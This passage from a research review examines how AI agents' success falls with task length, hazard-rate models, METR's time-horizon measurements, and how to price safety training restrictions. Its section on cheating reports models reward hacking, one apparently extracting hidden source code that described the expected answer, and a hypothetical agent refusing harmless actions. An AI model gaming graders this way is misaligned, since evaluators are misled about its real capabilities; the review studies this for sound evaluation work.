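Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, and that errors must therefore be correlated. They treat tasks in the third group as about four times as long as those in the first, so if errors were independent, a model's success rate on the third group should be its rate on the first raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B this predicts 33%, and the model achieved 22%. But by the same calculation on their published figures, eight of the ten models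 did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, scored 92.9% on the first group and should have scored about 74% on the third, but it scored 84.8%. The groups also contained different tasks, so neither result is strong evidence about what happens within a single run.

They also counted "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently. Their detector looks for a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses. With their settings, this means roughly four or more different tools in five calls, following a less varied period. Meltdowns by this definition occurred in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, compared with 4% on the shortest tasks for both. No other model exceeded 4% in any group.

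Those two models were also among the best on the longest tasks. Khanal and colleagues think that stronger models try more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them. The detector may also be flagging ordinary work that needs many tools. It would miss an agent that called one tool over and over, which is another common way to get stuck.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. In most of these settings, success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply as tasks grew longer. The drop came very early for web tasks and much later for operating system and database tasks.

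If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the curve would instead fall fastest at the start. A sharp later drop could mean that errors cause more errors, or that the agent has reached some limit, such as the amount of text it can handle. It could also come from measuring length in subtasks, since an extra subtask may add several steps.

A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. One was accumulated errors, such as when an agent leaves a filter out of an early database table and then bases all its later analysis on that table. Planning errors and forgotten instructions were also common. The model's labels agreed well with a human annotator's on 40 runs, although two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

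### Errors that differ from run to run

An agent that always fails a task in the same way has a different problem from one that fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from an Anthropic research fellowship, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that repeats on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

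In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and safety questions, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Incoherence also rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same problem, so the fact that harder problems need more reasoning may not fully explain the pattern. Larger models were less incoherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks size made no difference or made incoherence worse.

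The study measures the kinds of errors models make rather than the number, so it doesn't show that later steps are less reliable. Its method also only works on tasks with a clearly defined right answer. Still, it suggests that when an agent loses capability on long tasks, it will often fail more frequently at tasks it can sometimes do, rather than become unable to do certain tasks at all. A developer who ran each task once before and once after an intervention could easily mistake that loss for chance.

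### Compounding as a starting point

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent compounding "a useful null model", meaning a simple assumption to start from and test, not an established law. They think long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. They found no general theory that explains the evidence.

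The main example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was.

The first half of this verdict is well supported. The second half depends heavily on one benchmark, and it conflicts less with compounding than it may seem to, because p^n also implies that every run is either fine or lost if one unrepaired error ruins a task. Compounding is the wrong description only if the risk of going off course depends on what has already happened in the run. The injected-error test is the best evidence that it sometimes does.

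The simple formula is therefore still reasonable for a first estimate if the error rate comes from long runs. An estimate based on single-step accuracy could be too high or too low.

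## What success rates at different task lengths reveal about failure within a task

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the shape of that decline might show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. This matters because extra errors shorten the time horizon more if the hazard falls than if it rises. Several people have tried to find out from METR's results, but the most recent work suggests that success rates at different task lengths aren't enough to tell which it does.

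### The case for a falling hazard

Ord's original model gave every minute of human work the same risk. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution. Under this curve, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the scale and κ (kappa) the shape. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. Below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

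Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. The estimates of κ clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved, so progress seemed to come from a lower hazard throughout the task and not from a change in its shape.

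If the shape were 0.6, agents would be much worse at short tasks than Ord had thought. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard. Safety interventions that raise the hazard would also shorten the horizon more, since doubling the hazard would divide the horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, instead of 2.

Ord was cautious about these fits. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and the two differ so much on very short tasks that the 99% horizon is twenty times longer on the log-logistic. Ord was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very good 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A more human-like κ would have explained the difference, but its estimated κ was close to that of other agents.

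Ord had mentioned another possible explanation for the whole pattern in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human work, and averaging over them would make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant within each task.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Suppose that half the tasks at each length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones.

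| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Constant-hazard prediction from the one-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, because nearly all of the eight-hour tasks the agent completes are easy. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, which isn't true of any task in the example.

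Demographers have known about this effect since at least the 1970s. They use the word "frailty" for the unobserved differences that make some people more likely to die than others, and task difficulty plays the same role in Zhao's analysis.

Zhao proves that the confusion is close to complete. METR's log-logistic curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If tasks vary in difficulty in the right way, with the same spread at every length, any within-task shape κ of at least β produces exactly this curve. At β = 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could be falling slightly, constant or rising fast. More tasks would make the curve more precise without narrowing the choice.

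Likewise, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within a task is 0.6 or more. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which Ord would read as a steeply falling hazard.

A steep enough curve can rule out a falling hazard. If the 80% horizon on a log-logistic curve is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is above 1, and only a rising hazard fits in Zhao's model. In the figures Ord used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was almost exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon.

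There is good evidence that real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied repeated runs by 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, the model should have succeeded every time or failed every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual figure was 83%.

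Customer-service agents show the same pattern. According to Khanal and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs in τ-bench, and on all eight runs of a task 25% of the time. If every task had a 61% chance of success, all eight runs would have succeeded only 2% of the time. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose this kind of gap as a simple test for hidden differences between tasks. They add that runs can also agree for other reasons, such as a shared prompt template.

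The size of the differences is harder to establish. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at only 0.8 minutes when it averaged over the easy and hard tasks at each length. People at METR pointed out in reply that their published figure of 15 minutes is also supposed to average over easy and hard tasks. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model, which gave 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's published ones.

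The statistician suspected that the disagreement came from tasks whose human times are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. A task wrongly recorded as short will look unusually hard for its length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that such noise would generally push the 80% horizon down, as would a falling hazard.

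### What repeated runs add

In the example with easy and hard tasks, two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed 25% of the time for hard tasks and 84% of the time for easy ones, or 55% on average. A single run of a two-hour task also succeeds 55% of the time because, under a constant hazard, doing an hour's work twice carries the same risk as doing two hours' work once.

If all one-hour tasks were instead equally difficult, two runs of the same task would both succeed 50% of the time (0.71 × 0.71). The average success rates could still match those in the table if the hazard fell during each task, so only repeated runs could distinguish the two cases.

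Zhao turns this into a method for measuring κ. If runs of the same task are independent, the pass^2 curve has the same form as the single-run curve, with every length divided by 2^(1/κ). With a constant hazard, the pass^2 horizon is half the ordinary horizon. It is less than half if the hazard falls within tasks and more than half if the hazard rises.

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases of individual run results, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. Across several hundred combinations of model and method, no confidence interval lay entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one. That is fair, because many of the intervals are wide.

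The results leaned towards a rising hazard for the leading models in the data, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. In the main analysis, the entire interval was in the rising-hazard range for all five of these models in the older release and for nine of ten in the newer one. But when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, this was true for only three of five and none of ten.

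Another weakness is that runs launched together might fail together, for instance because of a faulty server. Their matching results would then look like a difference in task difficulty, which would bias the method towards finding a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the estimates still pointed to a rising hazard for all five models in the older release, and for three of the five that Zhao could still analyse in the newer one. An anonymous paper under review for ICLR 2027, which Zhao describes, also used repeated runs and found within-task shapes above 1.

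### The prefix assumption

Even a perfect estimate from repeated runs would show what happens within a task only if the first part of a long task is exactly as hard as the same work would be as a separate task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If it holds, agents should get through the first hour of a four-hour task without failing as often as they complete one-hour tasks.

Real tasks may not be like this. A four-hour programming task may involve a larger codebase and longer instructions than a one-hour task, which would make it harder from the first minute. Success rates would then fall faster as tasks get longer, and the method would wrongly imply that the hazard rises as the agent works.

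METR never runs the same task at two lengths. Zhao proves that if final results are consistent with the prefix assumption, no analysis of those results can show that the assumption is false. The results could refute it in unusual cases, such as when longer tasks have a higher success rate. But if long tasks are harder from the beginning, success falls faster with length, and a single survival curve can always fit that decline.

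Zhao tested the assumption directly by giving models a chain of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplied its previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. The short version had 24 steps, and the 48-step version began with the same 24. Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning switched on, attempted 100 chains at each length, eight times each.

The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. It did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 chains, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

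Zhao repeated the comparison on new chains and found a loss each time. In one repetition, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption is therefore far from true on this task.

Most of Qwen3-8B's loss came from the longer input. A 48-step task comes with longer lists of numbers, so Zhao ran an experiment that separated the length of the lists from the number of answers requested. The total loss in this experiment was 9.5 percentage points. Longer lists accounted for 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 answers instead of 24 from the same lists added 1.3 points to the loss, which could easily be chance. An extra instruction to output only the first 24 values seems to have helped slightly, which accounts for the remaining −3.3 points.

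The longer lists also led the model to write 42% more text, so the experiment can't show whether the extra errors came from trouble finding the right number in the list or from a longer chain of reasoning.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did the same task at lengths of 48 and 96 steps. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer version. Longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of that drop. Requesting more answers accounted for another 11.4, though some of that loss came from long runs that never gave a readable answer.

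Because every step in the chains could be checked, Zhao could also examine the hazard within a run without the prefix assumption. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would equal the chance that two separate runs both got the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, the chance of getting all 48 right was 49.5 percentage points lower than that. The hazard therefore rose within at least some of the chains, much as accuracy fell in the running-sum experiments.

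But methods that use only final results exaggerated the rise. On the same kind of chain, one such method estimated a shape of 7.45, compared with 4.20 when estimated from the steps within runs. The same exaggeration could explain some or all of the rising hazard that Zhao found in METR's data.

An arithmetic chain is very different from an agent repairing software, so the size of these effects may not carry over, but the warning about method does. METR's curve gives no good reason to believe that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and the repeated runs don't establish that they become more likely to fail.

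### What it costs to multiply the existing errors

A developer who wants to estimate how much a training restriction reduces an agent's performance can avoid much of this dispute. The argument below is an inference from Zhao's algebra and does not appear in the paper.

Suppose a restriction multiplies the cumulative hazard of every task by k. If the original agent's cumulative hazard on a task is H, its chance of success is p = e^(−H). The restricted agent's chance is e^(−kH), which equals p^k. That is also the chance that the original agent would succeed on every one of k independent runs of the task.

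This holds for each task, so it also holds for the average over tasks of a given length. The restricted agent's success rate at any length equals the original agent's pass^k at that length, and therefore

restricted agent's 50% horizon = original agent's pass^k horizon.

The result does not depend on how hard any task is or when in the task the agent fails. It also doesn't need the prefix assumption, because it uses only final outcomes. Before training a restricted version, a developer could run the existing agent several times on each task to estimate how much the success rate would fall if errors doubled or quadrupled.

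METR's data already contain such runs. According to Zhao, *The Reliability Gap* (Merlet Echavarría, 2026) reports pass^4 horizons that were on average 2.33 times shorter than single-run horizons in the older release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. Merlet Echavarría uses the ratio to measure how unreliable agents are. It is also an estimate of how much a restriction would shorten the horizon if it made every existing kind of error four times as common.

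| Basis for the estimate | Effect of four times the errors on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Equally hard tasks, constant hazard | Divided by 4 |
| Equally hard tasks, falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | Divided by about 10 |
| Repeated runs on METR's tasks | Divided by about 2.4 |

The measured drop in success rate is smaller because agents solve many tasks almost every time and others almost never. Multiplying a tiny risk of failure still leaves a small risk, and tasks that an agent already fails can't lower its success rate any further. For example, an agent might succeed half the time across a group of tasks. If it has an even chance on every task, four times the hazard cuts its success rate from 50% to 6%. If it always solves 45% of the tasks, never solves another 45% and has an even chance on the last 10%, the same increase cuts its success rate only to 45.6%.

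The discount appears only when runs have the same outcome more often than a mixture of constant hazards would allow, as they do in METR's data. Differences in difficulty alone are not enough. In the earlier example, with half-lives of one hour and eight hours, doubling the hazard would still halve the 50% horizon exactly.

Estimating the effect of smaller increases in errors requires one more assumption, that the horizon shrinks by a fixed power of k, as in Zhao's model. The ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to a power of about 0.62. Doubling the errors would then divide the horizon by about 1.5, and increasing them by 10% would shorten it by about 6% instead of 9%. Zhao's median estimates for the leading models imply smaller losses. Four times the errors would divide those models' horizon by 1.7 in the older release and 2.0 in the newer one.

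These figures are too low if runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the task. Zhao looked for extra agreement between runs in the same batch and found none, but in simulations the test usually failed to detect a correlation of 0.1. The figures are also too low if a restriction multiplies errors more on long tasks than on short ones.

### What it costs to add new errors

The discount disappears if a restriction introduces a new way to fail that can occur at any step of any task. In the earlier example, the agent starts to ruin tasks by refusing a harmless action about once per thousand steps. This multiplies the chance of success on every 700-step task by 0.999^700, or 0.496, including tasks that the original agent always solved.

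In the group where the agent always solves 45% of the tasks, new errors would lower its overall success rate from 50% to about 25%, while doubling its existing errors would lower it only to 47.5%. New errors compound in full, as in the simple formula p^n.

Their effect on the time horizon can be larger than the simple formula predicts. The table below starts with an agent whose 50% horizon is 700 minutes of human work. The last column uses METR's form of curve with β = 0.8 and a power of 0.62 for multiplied errors. This value of β is typical of the leading models in Zhao's tables.

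| Change | Horizon if tasks are equally hard | Horizon with differences like those in METR's data |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 700 minutes | 700 minutes |
| Existing errors double | 350 minutes | about 455 minutes |
| One new fatal error per 1,000 minutes | about 350 minutes | about 290 minutes |

When all tasks are equally hard, the two kinds of change cause the same reduction in the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. When tasks vary in difficulty as much as METR's do, the new errors reduce that length more. This is because the success rate rises only slowly as tasks get shorter, so tasks have to be much shorter before the agent succeeds half the time again.

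New errors remove a larger share of the horizon as agents improve, as they do under the simple formula. They would cut a 7,000-minute horizon to about 570 minutes, while doubling the existing errors would still cut it by only about a third.

A developer can look for new errors by running the restricted agent on tasks that the original agent solved every time. If the restricted agent fails a noticeable share of them, and fails more often on the longer ones, the restriction has probably added errors and the developer shouldn't apply the discount. But a few successful runs are weak evidence that the original agent always solves a task, since an agent that fails 5% of the time still has a 66% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

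## How time horizons are measured and how precise they are

METR times people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. Horizons are clearly growing fast, but any single estimate is rough. The error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, which is about as much as an agent's horizon would change if its error rate doubled.

### METR's procedure

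Before its November 2026 update, METR used Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the tasks as self-contained and gradable by a program. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals new problems. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems would not count as a long task, because 1,000 people could do one each.

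METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically has about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

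METR first uses a small, separate set of tasks to help choose a harness for the agent it is testing. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Software flags runs that may involve reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the grading instead of doing what was asked), and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. An evaluation usually takes at least a week or two.

The calculation doesn't use the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for ten hours.

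### From success rates to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are numbers estimated from the agent's results. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when p is 50%, and it falls by b each time the task doubles in length. (This is equivalent to the log-logistic curve in Zhao's analysis, with b equal to 0.693 times his β.) Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task less weight the larger its family of variants is. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four tasks that have no variants.

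Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces figures from METR's data file, in which Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. Those two figures imply that a is about 4.40 and b about 0.536. To read the 50% horizon from the curve, set the left side to zero:

log₂(t) = 4.40 / 0.536 ≈ 8.2, so t ≈ 2^8.2 ≈ 294 minutes, or 4.9 hours.

For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386:

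log₂(t) = (4.40 − 1.386) / 0.536 ≈ 5.6, so t ≈ 49 minutes.

The same curve gives the model a 91% chance of succeeding on 15-minute tasks, 67% on two-hour tasks and 41% on eight-hour tasks. These are averages over tasks that can differ widely. METR found that among 90-minute to three-hour tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

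Because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. In a note for METR on the measure's limitations, Kwa explains that if a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. By the same reasoning, a safety intervention that hurt an agent only on very long tasks should make the curve steeper and could appear to raise its 80% horizon. Developers should therefore look at the raw success rates at each task length as well as the horizons.

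### The November 2026 figures

Kinniment and colleagues tested models on a new suite with much longer tasks for METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but gives no success rate. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

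That is much faster than the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025. Part of the difference comes from the period covered. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters, because the previous task suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods.

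The new suite also has open-ended tasks that require judgment, and models do worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

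AI agents are improving at tasks that require judgment. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are still too few judgment tasks to measure how fast agents are improving. Time horizons measured on tasks with checkable answers don't apply to judgment tasks, and a safety intervention could affect an agent's judgment differently from its coding.

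### How wide the intervals are

METR has published several estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, and they illustrate how much precision to expect.

| Estimate | Tasks | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published, late 2025 | 170 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| New task suite, January 2026 | 228 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| After a correction to the fitting method in March 2026 | 228 | about 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h |

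The central estimate hardly changed, but the upper end of the first interval was 11 times its lower end. Kwa did not know whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval narrowed mainly because the new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14.

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample and records how much the horizon varies. The intervals therefore mostly reflect how much the estimate might have changed with different tasks. They do not account for errors that affect every sample, such as consistently overestimating how long the tasks take humans.

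The old suite had too few long tasks for the best models of 2026. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, didn't take the figure literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for it and says it is very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for which Metavert gives 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, in which only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

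METR has since added much longer tasks, but any suite becomes less precise as models approach its longest tasks.

Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than measuring either one alone, because an unusually hard set of tasks will usually lower both scores. Kwa says that the error bars for such comparisons are "a bit smaller", but also that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The curve helps explain why, since shortening Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 10% while keeping the same slope would lower its success rate by at most about two percentage points at any task length. Even halving the horizon would lower it by at most 13 points.

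A change of harness can have a larger effect than that. When METR replaced the software it used to run its evaluations, it tested five models on the same tasks with both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, an increase of about a third, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores for o3 and GPT-4o but not for Sonnet 4.5, so the largest increase in minutes may have been due to chance.

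### Cheating and uncertain human times

Some errors, such as those caused by cheating, don't shrink with more runs. METR (2026) couldn't give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

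According to Metavert, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Other models had this problem too. In a report on models from early 2026, METR had reviewed runs graded as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

How METR scores cheating can greatly change how much capability a safety intervention appears to remove. If an intervention only stops an agent from cheating, the agent's time horizon will appear to fall sharply when cheating counts as success. When cheating counts as failure, the horizon will stay the same, or rise if the agent now solves some of the tasks it used to cheat on.

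The human times are another source of error. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The November suite also relies mostly on estimates, according to Faisal. METR uses the geometric mean of the human times, and the ordinary average would make task times about 25% longer.

METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, although someone who gave up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Kwa argues in defense that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but acknowledges that including them would make the measured times longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

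The same analysis treated every human time as uncertain instead of exactly known, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The error could be much larger if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger people, which remains untested, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and this could affect the doubling time.

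If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are all wrong by the same factor, this doesn't affect the estimated percentage by which a safety intervention shortens an agent's time horizon. For example, if every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, the horizons of the original and restricted agents are both twice as long, and their ratio is the same. But if only the estimates for long tasks are wrong, the ratio will be wrong too.

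### Whether equal ratios are equal gains

METR's curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time they double in length. If so, a fall in the horizon from 20 minutes to 10 minutes would mean the same loss of ability as a fall from 20 hours to 10 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data. They used all the models' results to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to how long the task takes humans.

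Task difficulty barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The two statistical models also predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's curve did on all 12 measures.

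Where tasks get only slightly harder as they get longer, a small change in ability can cause a large change in the time horizon. This may partly explain why METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR changed task suites. A developer testing a safety intervention on a small model could see a similar drop and think the intervention had reduced the model's ability far more than it had.

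The leading models passed this range long ago. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same straight line, so there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond the lengths they could test.

They also estimated each model's general ability directly, and after rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability even where it is a poor guide to the length of task a model can do.

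### How well the tasks represent real work

Much of the criticism of METR's graph concerns what people infer from it. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, posts that share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects this inference. It says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

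METR also acknowledges that its human times are for people who don't know the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. They would probably take longer than someone who had worked on the same code for years. METR reasonably argues that the comparison is fair because the agents lack this background too, but an experienced employee would still need to adjust for the difference. A task that takes a newcomer four hours might take the employee only one, so the agent's horizon would be shorter if measured by the employee's time.

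The strict instructions and automatic grading are harder to defend as typical of ordinary work. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Kwa adds that AI companies can train models on almost anything that a program can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to overestimate how well models do on other tasks.

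In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to quantify the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google at an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

Naam extrapolated those estimates from the models' scores on a separate index that combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. The extrapolation could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert gives an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours on METR's old suite, which is more than ten times the figures from inside the companies. Some of the employees' requests may have been impossible, which would make the real-world horizons look too short. According to Faisal,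 OpenAI says that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on the kind in METR's original suite.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other domains, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

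Human time may be the wrong unit for some kinds of work. OpenAI found that the price of freelance software jobs, which ought to reflect the hours they take, was unrelated to whether a model could do them, and Kwa doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If success hardly falls as tasks get longer, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and a few percentage points' difference in success can move the 50% horizon by hours or days. In that case, a developer would do better to report the change in success rate directly.

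## Expressing the cost of a training restriction as a change in time horizon

A developer could measure the effect of a training restriction by training two models that differ only in the restriction and reporting the ratio of their time horizons on the same tasks. If the 50% horizon is 20 hours for the unrestricted model and 18 hours for the restricted one, the restriction shortens the horizon by 10%. The developer can also use the rate at which horizons are growing to convert this loss into a delay in months.

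### Two models that differ in one thing

Both models need the same data, computing power and harness, and the developer should tune the restricted model's training as carefully as the other's. Otherwise the ratio will partly reflect inexperience with a new method. Models trained in exactly the same way still differ slightly by chance, so developers should train several of each kind where that is affordable, usually with small models. The ratio leaves out extra spending, such as wages for people who judge a model's steps, which is a separate cost.

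Published horizons are a poor substitute, because finished models from different companies differ in many ways besides their training restrictions. The ratio of two models' horizons also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed task suites, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to Opus 4.5's therefore rose by about 40%, although neither model had changed. Two versions of one model probably have more similar strengths, so the ratio of their horizons should depend less on the tasks. The developer should still say which tasks it used.

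The way the developer fits the curves matters too. METR estimates the level, a, and the slope, b, of its curve separately for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian also tried a version with the same slope for every agent, and it predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of their 12 measures. With a shared slope, the base-2 logarithm of the 50% horizon is a/b, so

new horizon / old horizon = 2^((a_new − a_old) / b).

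With a shared slope, the restriction shortens the 50% and 80% horizons by the same percentage, and chance differences in slope can't distort the comparison. But sharing the slope also makes damage that falls only on long tasks harder to detect.

### Converting the ratio to months

The conversion is

delay = doubling time × log₂(old horizon / new horizon).

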